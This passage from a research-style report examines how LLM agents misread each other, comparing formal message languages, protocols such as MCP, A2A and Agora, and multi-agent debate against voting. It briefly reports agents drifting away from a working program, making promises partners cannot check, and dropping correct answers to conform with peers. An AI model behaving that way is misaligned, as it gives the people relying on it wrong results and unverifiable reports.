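| Began with a correct program and kept it | 1 | 0 |
| Began with a correct program and drifted away | 1 | 2 |
| Never had a correct program | 3 | 5 |

Only a pair of DeepSeek-R1 agents had lasting success, but this is weak evidence about conventions. That pair used a version of the model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while the mixed pairs used DeepSeek-R1 versions with 7 or 14 billion. The larger version might have succeeded with any partner. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the model's size and design, and they ran only one task, twice per pair.

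The cases of drift are more informative. Three pairs wrote a correct program at the start but abandoned it after 3, 21 and 69 iterations, and none returned to it. In most cases the Designer started the drift by bringing up related topics. The agents in the pair that lasted 69 iterations were both copies of Llama 3.3, so sharing a model didn't prevent drift. The agents had no rule for recognising when the job was done, and a Designer whose role is to make suggestions can always make another. If the Programmer treats each suggestion as an instruction, the pair will eventually replace a working program.

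Agreement in wording was a poor predictor of success here too. Two copies of Qwen3 kept their messages similar and wrote C code that always compiled, but they never produced the program Basu and colleagues had asked for.

### Shared conventions and shared blind spots

Suppose the same model runs both warehouse agents, the dispatcher and the driver, and neither has instructions about how rows are numbered. Both will probably count from the top, so they will understand each other. But if this warehouse counts from the bottom, they will agree on the wrong cell. A driver running on a different model might count from the bottom and reach the parcel. Its report would then not match the dispatcher's map, and the dispatcher might realize that nobody had told it how the rows were numbered.

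Davidson and colleagues found some evidence for this difference. After controlling for model strength, the odds of any disagreement in a maze conversation were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. Fewer disagreements could mean fewer misreadings or fewer chances to catch a mistake. Disagreements about reference frames and strategy, as opposed to facts about the maze, made up about the same share of the total in both kinds of pair. That share should have been larger in mixed pairs if clashing conventions caused most of their extra disagreements. This suggests that mixed pairs also dispute more facts, which could expose errors, but the category of reference frames and strategy is too broad to rule out a difference in conventions.

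Whether a mixed pair does better than two copies of the same model depends on how these effects balance. Suppose an agent gets 20 tasks in 100 wrong. A copy of it would make the same mistake in 18 of those and object in 2, while a different model would make the same mistake in 8 and object in 12. The mixed pair therefore has ten more chances to correct an error. If its differing conventions cause more than ten extra failures among the other 80 tasks, it does worse overall, even if every objection leads to a correction. Some objections may not, since the agent with the correct answer may be the one that gives way.

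Developers can get some of both advantages by running different models and giving them all the same explicit conventions, such as a fixed end to count from, standard units, and percentages instead of words like "likely". This keeps the models' independent judgement and prevents many misreadings, but not those caused by conventions nobody anticipated, like that of the Hanabi agent for which every colour meant "play your fifth card".

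## Do formal message languages prevent misreading better than free conversation?

A designer can build conventions into the format of every message, so that an agent can send a price or a location only in the agreed form. Computer scientists developed languages on this principle in the 1990s because the programs they wanted to connect couldn't interpret ordinary sentences. Language-model agents can interpret them, and the protocols that developers now use to connect these agents standardise much less of what a message means.

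### Naming the act

One of the early languages was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) describes KQML's message types, called performatives, as expressing an attitude towards the content. If the content is "parcel in bay 3", the performative `tell` makes the message a statement, while `ask-if` makes it a question. The sender writes the content in a separate formal language, using terms from an ontology, which lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) define as a formal specification of a set of terms. A warehouse's ontology might define "row 1" as the row nearest the loading door. An agent that counted from the other end would then be contradicting a written definition.

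The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body of companies and universities, developed a similar language called FIPA-ACL. A draft, FIPA (2000), defined 22 acts, including inform, request and propose. The later message standard, FIPA (2002), has 13 fields, of which only the performative is compulsory. The draft gives this example of an offer to sell plums, with its content slightly simplified here.

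| Field | Value | What it tells the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| performative | propose | The sender offers to do something on a condition |
| sender | j | Who is making the offer |
| receiver | i | Who the offer is for |
| content | sell plum 50; price of plum = 5 | What the sender would do, and the condition |
| language | FIPA-SL | Which formal language the content uses |
| ontology | fruit-market | Which list defines "plum", "price" and "sell" |
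| in-reply-to | proposal2 | Which earlier message this one answers |

If the sender had written only "50 boxes of plums, $5", the receiver might have taken it for a report of a past sale, an order or an offer. The performative shows which one is meant, just as `request` stops a receiver from mistaking an instruction for a report. Having to choose a performative also makes the sender decide what kind of message it is sending, whereas in free conversation a planner can write that the driver "could check the next aisle" without deciding whether that is an order.

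The numbers are less clear. According to FIPA's description of the example, the agent is selling 50 boxes for $5, but the message doesn't mention boxes or dollars. It also doesn't specify whether 5 is the price of one box or of all 50, so the bill could be 250 or 5. The fruit-market ontology might define all this, but the message includes only the ontology's name, and senders may omit even that if they think everyone knows which one applies. The 2002 standard acknowledges that sender and receiver may interpret references to things differently. It also has senders give reply deadlines in their own platform's time, which can cause mistakes between time zones.

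The example contains two other errors. A closing bracket is missing, which a parser would catch. The message is supposed to continue an earlier one in which j asked i to sell plums, but here j offers to sell them to i. With the bracket restored, the message would be valid, so someone would have to compare it with the earlier one to see that the buyer and seller had changed places.

FIPA did provide for repair by requiring every compliant agent to support an act called not-understood, which returns the problem message with a reason. Like "Huh?" in conversation, an agent sends it only when it notices a problem. In another of FIPA's examples, a scheduler asks a robot to deliver a box to `(loc 12 19)`. The robot agrees and repeats the location exactly, as the warehouse driver might with "(2,3)". If the two number the floor differently, neither message will reveal the difference.

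### Meanings that nobody can check

FIPA defined its acts by what the sender believes and intends. Agent i may inform agent j of a statement φ only if

B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ).

B_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif_j φ means that j leans one way without being sure. The sender, i, must believe φ and must not think that the receiver, j, already has a view on it. The message is meant to make j believe φ, although j may decide not to trust i.

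The warehouse dispatcher could have saved the delivery by naming the new bay to the recharged driver as a precaution, but under this rule an agent can't inform another of something it thinks the other already knows.

*Agent Communication Languages* (Singh, 1998) argues that a standard should not define messages by the private states of individual agents. Nobody outside an agent can inspect its beliefs, so nobody can test whether its messages comply with such a standard. The objection applies just as well to language models, because if a tester asks an agent whether it believed what it sent, the answer is another message that can't be checked against the agent's beliefs.

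Singh's alternative defines a message by the public commitment it creates. Suppose the driver promises to bring a parcel to dock A by 15:00 if the dispatcher opens the gate by 14:30. A common way to write this is

C(driver, dispatcher, gate open by 14:30, parcel at dock A by 15:00),

which gives the agent that owes something, the agent it owes it to, the condition, and what it owes.

| Time | Event in the shared log | State of the commitment |
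|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | The driver sends the promise | Created, but conditional |
| 14:20 | The gate's sensor records that it is open | The driver now owes the delivery |
| 14:50 | The scanner at dock A records the parcel | Discharged |
| 15:00, if there has been no scan | The deadline passes | Violated |

If the gate had stayed shut past 14:30, the commitment would have lapsed without a violation. Anyone with the log can work out each state of the commitment without knowing what the driver believed. An inform message can work the same way, committing the sender to the truth of its statement.

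Commitments can make misreadings visible, though they don't prevent them. Suppose the driver thinks "dock A" is the south dock, but the scanner registered as dock A is at the north one. The driver delivers the parcel to the south dock on time, so the log shows a violation, which gives the two agents a reason to compare their maps. They can't tell from the log whether the driver misread the name or had a flat battery, so somebody still has to ask.

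This works only because the scanner is independent of the driver. If the only evidence were the driver's message "delivered to dock A", the log would show the commitment as discharged. The coding agents in CooperBench had this problem when they made promises their partners couldn't check. Fornara, Okouya and Colombetti combine the two traditions by keeping a FIPA-style message structure and defining messages by commitments. They express both in a formal web language so that software can reason about what a message means.

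### What current protocols fix

The older languages depended on ontologies that people had to write and maintain, and they were often too rigid for open-ended work, according to *Beyond Message Passing*, an April 2026 survey of 18 protocols by Yuan, Lyu and colleagues. Two of the best-known protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 to connect agents to one another.

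An MCP server is a program that publishes a list of tools. Each tool has a description and a schema, which specifies the fields a request must contain and the type of value each field accepts. An agent reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the fields. In A2A, an agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its abilities, address and login method. Another agent can then send it a task, which has an identifier and a state that both sides can look up.

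| | What the protocol fixes | What the agents still have to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Where to find a list of tools or abilities | Whether a described ability suits the job |
| Message format | The names and order of the parts | The text inside them |
| Tool schema | The destination must be a string of text | Which place the text refers to |
| Task state | Labels such as working, completed and failed | What counts as completed |

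Yuan and colleagues illustrate the gap with the request "Book a flight to Springfield". A human travel agent would ask whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts, but a `book_flight` tool that takes any text as its destination will accept "Springfield" without clarification. Requiring an airport code would remove the ambiguity for the tool, but the agent filling in the code would still have to know which city the customer meant.

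The task states have a similar weakness. Agents that disagree about when a coding task is done can all use the label "completed" without breaking the format. A2A describes agents' abilities in ordinary language as well as in schemas, and doesn't impose a common vocabulary. So the protocol reliably shows which task a message belongs to, but the agents must work out most of what the task involves from free text.

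The survey rates each protocol on nine features, three of which concern meaning: clarification, shared context and verification. MCP gets no credit for any of the three. A2A gets full credit for shared context, and also for clarification, because a receiving agent can send a question before it acts. But the survey also states that neither protocol specifies how agents should negotiate meaning when a request is ambiguous. Both can be true if A2A lets an agent ask but leaves the agent's model to determine when to ask. The ratings are based mainly on specifications, so they don't show how often agents ask for clarification.

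Developers have to fill this gap with prompts and custom code, which Yuan and colleagues describe as a hidden cost because each system does it differently. One company's planner may be instructed to give all distances in metres, and its partner from another company may not receive that instruction. The Agent Network Protocol brings back a lighter form of ontology by linking terms in a message to definitions in public web vocabularies, so two companies can share a meaning of "product" without writing their own list. However, the survey does not credit this protocol with supporting clarification.

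### Talking first, then writing the protocol

Agents can also write their own formal language. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, in which agents use ordinary language for rare exchanges and agree on a written protocol for frequent ones.

In their demonstration, one agent handles bookings for guided tours in London and has to warn customers about heavy rain. It gets forecasts from a second agent that runs on a different company's model. The agents begin in English. When using English becomes expensive, the booking agent proposes that each request contain a date and a location, and each reply a temperature, an amount of precipitation and a weather condition. The forecasting agent adds a date format, degrees Celsius, millimetres, and four allowed conditions: sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy. The booking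 agent accepts and writes the final document.

Each agent then writes a short program, called a routine, to handle its side. From then on, the routines exchange the data and neither agent has to run its language model. Every request includes a hash, a code computed from the document's text. Changing the text changes the hash, so the agents can't accidentally use different versions.

Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043, compared with an average of $0.020 for an exchange in English, so the protocol pays for itself by the third use. Marro and colleagues also ran 1,000 queries through a network of 100 agents on three different models, which cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with ordinary language alone. Negotiation accounted for only 6% of Agora's cost, and the remaining exchanges in ordinary language for 54%. The study doesn't report whether the agents misread each other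 less often with Agora.

A misreading during the negotiation could cause lasting errors. The hash confirms that both agents have the same text, but not that they interpret it the same way. The weather document defines the temperature as the one predicted "for that day", which could mean the maximum or the average. In its sample reply, a day with 5 mm of precipitation has the condition "cloudy". If the booking agent's routine warned customers only when the condition was "rainy", it would not warn them about that rain, even though both routines followed the document.

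Agora returns to ordinary language when a routine fails unexpectedly. But a wrong temperature is still a valid number, so it doesn't make the routine fail. In free conversation, a model reads every message and has another chance to notice the error. If a pair of agents had a 5% chance of discovering a misreading in each exchange, the misreading would have about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of surviving 50 exchanges. With a routine that never checks the document, that chance would stay at 100% until something outside the exchange revealed the error. Other agents can also download the document and adopt it without taking part in the negotiation.

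A fixed protocol makes errors consistent, which helps once somebody looks for them. The dispatcher and the driver might agree to send the row and column as separately labelled numbers. This would prevent the mix-up of rows and columns that two copies of grok-3 had in the maze, but it wouldn't settle which end the rows start from. A trial delivery to row 2 would expose a disagreement about that, and correcting one line of the protocol would fix every later order. The agents need a test case like this one, where the likely misreadings lead to different results. A sample message that only illustrates the format isn't enough.

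### Specifying what a reply must contain

A developer can also choose a middle option between free conversation and a formal language, letting agents write ordinary prose but listing what it has to include. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, using reports that agents write after a stretch of work. The requester was a scripted stand-in for a person who had seen only their own messages and files and the agent's earlier replies. A reply failed if the requester couldn't interpret it from that material, it was in the wrong language, or it didn't answer the request.

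To judge this, another model took the requester's role, wrote the questions the requester would need answered, and tried to quote a passage that answered each one. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of five human annotators 82% of the time.

Of 480 replies from eight models, 54% failed, ranging from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. Many failed replies pointed to material the requester had never seen or used labels the agent had made up while working. One reply cited a paper as "R07", its identifier in an index only the agent could see. Agents were hardest to understand when they had done the most work, with 70% of replies failing after three or more rounds of tool use. Agents can do this work without making up labels, though. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed replies contained one, compared with about two thirds of Claude Opus 5's.

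The researchers then had the agents rewrite 256 of the replies under different conditions.

| Condition | Replies that failed | Errors and omissions per reply |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 52% | 1.41 |
| A notice of what the requester had seen | 50% | 1.34 |
| The notice, plus a list of required contents | 43% | 1.07 |
| A different model rewrote the original reply | 36% | 1.13 |

The list required the agent to answer the latest message first, then give what it had done, the result, the next step, and where to check the evidence, and define every name the requester hadn't seen. The list reduced failures by about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 17), whereas the notice alone made no clear difference. This fits the earlier evidence that an agent may know about a partner's situation without acting on it. But the notice was part of the agent's initial instructions,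 while the list arrived just before the agent wrote its reply, so some of the benefit may come from the timing.

Even with the list, more than two in five replies failed. An instruction to define unfamiliar names helps only if the agent recognises which names are unfamiliar, and by then it has been using its own labels in its notes and files for hours. The rewriting model did better, perhaps partly because it was new to the work. It could also see the agent's full record, which a partner receiving the message usually can't.

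These results are about replies to people, so the rates may not carry over to messages between agents. A receiving agent with access to the same files could look up "R07", but it might also guess the meaning and carry on, whereas a person knows when a label means nothing to them. The four rules that Sun and colleagues gave to pairs of agents are a closer test of the same idea. Those rules also specified what messages had to include, and they also helped only partly.

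### What a schema catches and what it hides

The evidence for formal messages is clearest where the same exchange occurs many times and people already know how it can go wrong. Marro and colleagues give the example of open banking, whose data format covers a narrow range of well-understood concepts. Within that range, a program can reject every message that has a missing field or a date in the wrong format, which conversation between language models can't guarantee.

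However, designers can only add fields for the ambiguities they foresee. Adding a currency field to the plum message would settle whether the price is in dollars or euros, but not whether it includes tax. A designer could then add fields for tax and delivery charges, but each addition makes the format more precise for fruit sales and less usable for anything else. Some agent will eventually need to express something that no field covers.

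A language model will probably fill in a required field whether or not it has the information. If an order in plain text gives a price of 5 with no currency, the receiver can see that the currency is missing. If the schema requires a currency, the sender may enter "USD" because that is its usual assumption, and the receiver gets a valid message with no sign that the currency was a guess. A fixed list of values can cause the same problem. On a foggy day, the forecasting agent in Agora would have to choose from sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy, and the booking agent would not learn about the fog.

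Allowing "unknown" and "other" as values would let a sender indicate that it is unsure or that none of the options fits. The receiver would then have to ask a follow-up question, and a system that had replaced its language models with routines would need a rule for sending such messages back to the models.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* covers organisations that configure all their own agents. Such an organisation can impose one message format and change it when it finds a gap. Agents from different companies have no common authority to do this, so they would have to agree on a new version themselves, and a misunderstanding about one field could carry over into it.

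Combining structured fields with free text would avoid some of these problems, provided the text describes the content in a different way instead of repeating the fields. The dispatcher could send "row 2, column 3" in fields and add "the cell second from the loading door", so the driver could compare the two descriptions before it moves.

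## Does debate between agents correct errors or spread them?

Agents that understand each other's messages perfectly can still reach different answers, and they then need a way to settle on one. The method researchers have tested most is debate, which produced the transcripts that Pitre and colleagues examined. In the debates described here, the agents that argue also decide the answer, whereas in AI safety "debate" can also mean a contest in which two agents argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

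### The procedure and the early claim

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this kind of debate in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, set out the steps:

1. Each agent gets the question and answers it alone, giving reasons.
2. Each agent gets the question again, together with its own previous response and everyone else's. The prompt tells it to treat the other responses as "additional advice", examine all the solutions and give an updated answer.
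3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A program takes the most common answer from the last round.

The early experiments mostly used several copies of one model. The copies answered arithmetic and reasoning questions more accurately after a debate than one copy did alone. The reason seemed obvious, since an agent that has made a mistake can notice it when it reads a peer's correct working.

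### What a debate has to beat

A group that debates produces several answers and gets another attempt at the question. Both give it an advantage over a single agent, apart from any benefit of the conversation.

A majority vote among several agents can improve accuracy without any debate, because it filters out mistakes that only a few of them make. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller. Still, if a debate raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, a vote on the first answers might have done as well.

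The effect of another attempt can be much larger. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on hard arithmetic problems. A single agent answering once got 25.6% right. Ten copies that revised their answers without reading each other's got 61.0%, and ten that debated for the same number of revisions got 58.8%, so the improvement over a single agent didn't require debate.

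A fair test therefore compares debate with a majority vote on the agents' first answers, and with a reconsideration control, in which agents answer again as many times as they would in the debate but without seeing their peers' answers.

### Why counting answers changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that under certain conditions debate does not change an agent's expected belief in the correct answer. The agents in the proof treat each peer's answer as evidence for that answer, whatever reasons the peer gives.

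We can model an agent's opinion as an urn holding three balls marked with the correct answer and two marked with a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. When it hears a peer's answer, it adds a ball marked with that answer. If the peer's urn has the same mix, hearing the peer is like drawing from the agent's own urn, so we can follow a single urn. At each step, we draw a ball and return it with another of the same kind.

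- With probability 3/5 the ball is correct, and the urn then has four correct balls out of six.
- With probability 2/5 it is wrong, and the urn then has three correct balls out of six.

The expected share of correct balls after the draw is

3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6,

which is the share it began with. The same holds for every later draw. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present one, a martingale.

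The general case is hardly more complicated. If an agent's urn has A balls with a correct share of p, and it hears n peers whose urns have an average correct share of p̄, its expected new share is

(A·p + n·p̄) / (A + n).

This equals p whenever p̄ = p.

The average share of correct balls stays at 0.6, but individual urns drift away from it because each draw makes further draws of the same kind more likely. In the long run, about 69% of these urns have more correct balls than wrong ones, whereas a thousand draws from the original urn, with nothing added, would almost certainly give a correct majority. Agents that listen to each other thus lose some of the independence that makes a vote reliable.

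Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, and the vote came out ahead for both of their main models.

| Average accuracy, seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did slightly better than the vote on some individual benchmarks, such as medical questions. The average agent's accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, as the theory predicts. But the theory doesn't explain the results on simple arithmetic, where the Qwen agents' vote was right 99% of the time before debate and 67% after three rounds. A single agent was right 81% of the time, so the debate seems to have done harm here.

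The theorem also leaves out the quality of arguments, which was supposed to make debate work. An agent in this model gives a correct proof the same weight as a confident guess. If correct answers tend to come with better arguments, and agents can tell, a correct answer should add more balls than a wrong one, and its share should rise.

### When debate should beat a vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion from different assumptions. In their model, an agent assigns a probability to each possible way of understanding the task, which they call a latent concept. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using how likely each peer's response would be under each concept.

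Suppose an agent thinks that a right and a wrong reading of a question are equally likely, and then sees four responses. Three of them are twice as likely under the wrong reading. The fourth contains an argument that makes little sense under the wrong reading, so it is twenty times as likely under the right one. The odds in favour of the right reading become

20 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2.5 to 1.

A vote would have favored the wrong reading three to one. If the fourth response were only twice as likely under the right reading as under the wrong one, the odds of the right reading would be 1 to 4, and the agent would side with the majority.

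Hu and colleagues prove that a debate of this kind is more likely than the initial vote to produce the correct answer. They assume that:

- the right concept makes both the task itself and a correct answer more likely than any other concept does;
- no agent gives any concept a probability of zero at the start;
- the agents' responses are independent once the concept is fixed;
- at least one initial response fits the right concept better than any other.

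The second assumption excludes agents like the mistaken warehouse driver, which was certain that the dispatcher's records went by odd and even bays. The third assumption is hard to maintain after the first round. If an agent repeats a claim from a peer's message, a third agent that treats the two statements as independent counts the same evidence twice. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying can violate this assumption.

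They also compared debate with voting for groups of seven agents, in 22 combinations of model and benchmark. Debate scored higher in 15, lower in 6 and the same in 1. With Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash, debate beat voting on all six benchmarks, by up to 4 points, but with Llama-3.1-8B it scored almost 8 points lower on one. Most of the differences are small compared with their margins of error. The comparison also didn't test agents that reconsidered their answers without debating, so some of the gains may come from the second attempt. In their breakdown of one benchmark, most groups were entirely right or entirely wrong by the second round. The urn model predicts much less uniformity, so these agents were probably doing more than adding up answers.

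The two theorems don't contradict each other. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim et al., 2026) describes them as covering different cases. Debate neither helps nor hurts when the agents are interchangeable and nothing distinguishes a correct response from the others, but it helps when a correct response carries more information than the wrong ones. Which case applies to real agents is an empirical question.

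### Separating peers from second thoughts

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence. The researchers had five GPT-4o agents answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. At least two agents disagreed on 1,048 questions. The researchers had complete records for 1,040 of these, which gave them 5,200 agent-question pairs.

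They then had each agent reconsider its first answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasons.

| What the agent saw | Agents that changed their answer | Agents that were right, disputed questions | Majority right, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| No peers | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
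| Peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

So 37% of the answers changed with no peer input. Without this control, most of those changes would have looked like the effect of peers. The figure isn't typical of all questions, because the disputed ones were selected for the variation in GPT-4o's answers. It also depends on the instructions. On another benchmark, 8.8% of answers changed when the prompt only told the agent to answer again, and 16.7% when it explicitly asked the agent to reconsider.

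Agents kept 3,277 answers after reconsidering them, but switched 960 of these (29.3%) to a peer's answer when they saw what their peers had chosen. In 349 cases a wrong answer became right, in 295 a right one became wrong, and in 316 the agent swapped one wrong answer for another.

Peer influence looks almost useless in these totals partly because many of the agents had no chance to improve. Of the agents that were wrong and stuck to their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the correct answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that were right with agents that were wrong but had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's own answer. When a correct answer was available, it had some advantage over wrong ones. About 33% of the wrong agents switched to the correct answer, while 24% of the right agents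 switched to a wrong one.

That advantage didn't improve the group's decisions. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full debate corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so debate could have had a small effect in either direction.

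Individual agents became more accurate even though the group didn't. An experiment by Hao and colleagues helps to explain why. They showed an agent constructed answers from four peers and controlled how many were right, using 250 questions for each condition.

| Correct peers, of four | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One correct peer among four helped a little, but the large jump came when the correct peers were no longer outnumbered. An agent that responds like this mostly joins the larger side. That improves its own accuracy when the larger side is right, but leads it to abandon a correct minority when the larger side is wrong. Either way, its switch doesn't change which answer wins a majority vote.

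Debate also can't help when no agents disagree. The reported accuracies imply that all five agents started with the same wrong answer on roughly 550 of the 4,900 questions. These questions account for nearly half of the group's initial mistakes, and the second round didn't include any of them.

Agents kept another 487 answers after reconsidering them and after seeing their peers' answers, but switched to a peer's answer once they read the peers' reasons. Slightly more of these switches went from right to wrong (166) than from wrong to right (146).

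Hao and colleagues tested how the presentation of a wrong answer affects whether a model adopts it. They took 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o seemed likely to give in, told it that it had previously answered correctly, and showed it one peer's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it was given alone, 78% when it came with generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when it came with a plausible but wrong argument about the question. The plausible argument also worked better than the bare answer on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (37% against 20%) and Qwen3-Plus (54% against 23%), but the generic text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to give in. These rates don't estimate what happens in ordinary debates, because the cases came from questions chosen for how easily a correct answer could be overturned.

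### Small models that talk themselves out of right answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna studied larger groups of weaker models. They ran ten copies of each of three models for three rounds on GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions they call MMLU-Hard. Besides the reconsideration control, they included a condition in which agents read reasons their peers had written about unrelated problems. This condition shows whether a change comes from what the peers say about the question or just from having more text to read.

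They also measured how often a correct agent became wrong after seeing its peers' responses (the vulnerability rate) and how often a wrong one became correct (the recovery rate).

| Task and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasons | Reconsidering alone | Vulnerability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
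| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Debate never beat reconsidering alone, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. The two Llama differences are small enough to be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-7B on the mathematics problems, debate did worse than reading reasons about unrelated problems, though some of the arithmetic in those reasons may have been useful.

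The worst result is Ministral's on mathematics. Agents with the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses, and the group ended less accurate than a single agent answering once. The agents also agreed with each other less after debating than after reconsidering alone, so simple conformity doesn't explain the result. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that the longer prompt disrupted the model's reasoning.

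In half of the table's rows, recovery is higher than vulnerability, which seems to mean that talking did the agents more good than harm. But the two percentages apply to different groups of agents. If a share a of the agents is right, with vulnerability v and recovery r, the share that is right after the next round is

a·(1 − v) + (1 − a)·r.

Debate raises average accuracy only if the starting accuracy, a, is below r/(r + v). For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, this break-even point is 18.9/(18.9 + 12.9), or about 59%, and a single agent starts at 57%. Ministral starts at its break-even point of 54%, and Llama starts at 46%, slightly above its break-even point of 42%. So on MMLU-Hard, debate should have left the average agent's accuracy roughly unchanged, much as in Choi and colleagues' urn model. On the mathematics problems, Ministral would have gained only if fewer than 13% of its agents had started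 out right.

Some features of the study may put debate at a disadvantage. The researchers cut off each peer's reasons at 140 tokens, so an agent might not see the step that would have convinced it. Models of this size are also far weaker than the ones companies now use for demanding work. In addition, all but one of the rows rest on samples of 100 questions.

### Groups of unequal ability

Copies of one model add little new information to a debate, so a group of different models might correct more errors. Wynn and colleagues tested groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They ran ten different groups on three benchmarks, with 100 questions each and five repetitions, and compared each group's votes before and after debate.

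Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons. The largest loss was 12 points, from 40% to 28%, when one Llama agent debated general-knowledge questions with two Mistral agents. Either model alone would have scored higher than 28%. The largest gain was 5.6 points, on the same benchmark, for the group with one GPT-4o-mini, one Llama and one Mistral agent. Even the group with two strong agents, both GPT-4o-mini, and one Mistral agent lost 0.4 to 2.2 points on each of the three benchmarks.

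Wynn and colleagues found that debating agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right. They suspect that training models to please users makes them too agreeable. Their experiment can't confirm this because it had no control in which agents reconsidered their answers without debating, and some agents might have dropped their right answers anyway.

### Why the studies disagree

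Studies disagree partly about what counts as a benefit. Early work compared a debating group with one agent, and most groups do better than one agent. Far fewer beat a vote, and in the two studies with a reconsideration control, debate added nothing to the group's accuracy. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) cites several other audits with similar results, including one from 2024 in which debate often failed to beat simpler ways of combining answers. Even with a fair baseline, the result can depend on the budget. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites a comparison in which debate or a related method won at some budgets and repeated sampling from one model won at others.

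Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers without input from peers. When Hao and colleagues had agents reconsider disputed MMLU-Pro questions alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In a debate among agents as unstable as Qwen3-Plus, many answers will change whatever the peers say.

The task may also matter. Qian had groups that included GPT-5.6 models, which are much newer than GPT-4o, discuss political and social questions with no correct answer. In over 90% of comparisons, agents ended with the option they had chosen at the start, even after turns in which they were told to be hostile. GPT-4o, by contrast, changed half of its answers on disputed exam questions after a full debate. Because the two studies used different models and different kinds of question, they can't show which difference made Qian's agents firmer, but they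 do show that agents don't always give in to their peers.

Whether debate corrects errors also depends on how many agents start out right. Agents tend to follow the majority, which helps when most of them are right and hurts when most are wrong. On a benchmark that the model usually gets right, agents will therefore seem to learn from each other, while on a harder one they will seem gullible.

### When the question itself is misread

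Almost all of these tests use questions that can be interpreted in only one way. The results therefore show how agents treat each other's conclusions, and applying them to misread messages requires some care.

Conversation looks more valuable in split-view tasks, where a partner holds facts that no vote or second attempt can supply. In most debate experiments, the agents have only their reasoning to share. Hao and colleagues' 77.35% therefore doesn't show that agents with different information should stop talking.

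However, a misinterpretation may be harder for a peer to correct than a wrong calculation. A wrong calculation contains a faulty step that the peer can find, but the warehouse driver's route to the wrong cell contains none. Sharing reasons may still help if the reasons happen to include where the counting starts, which a vote alone would not reveal.

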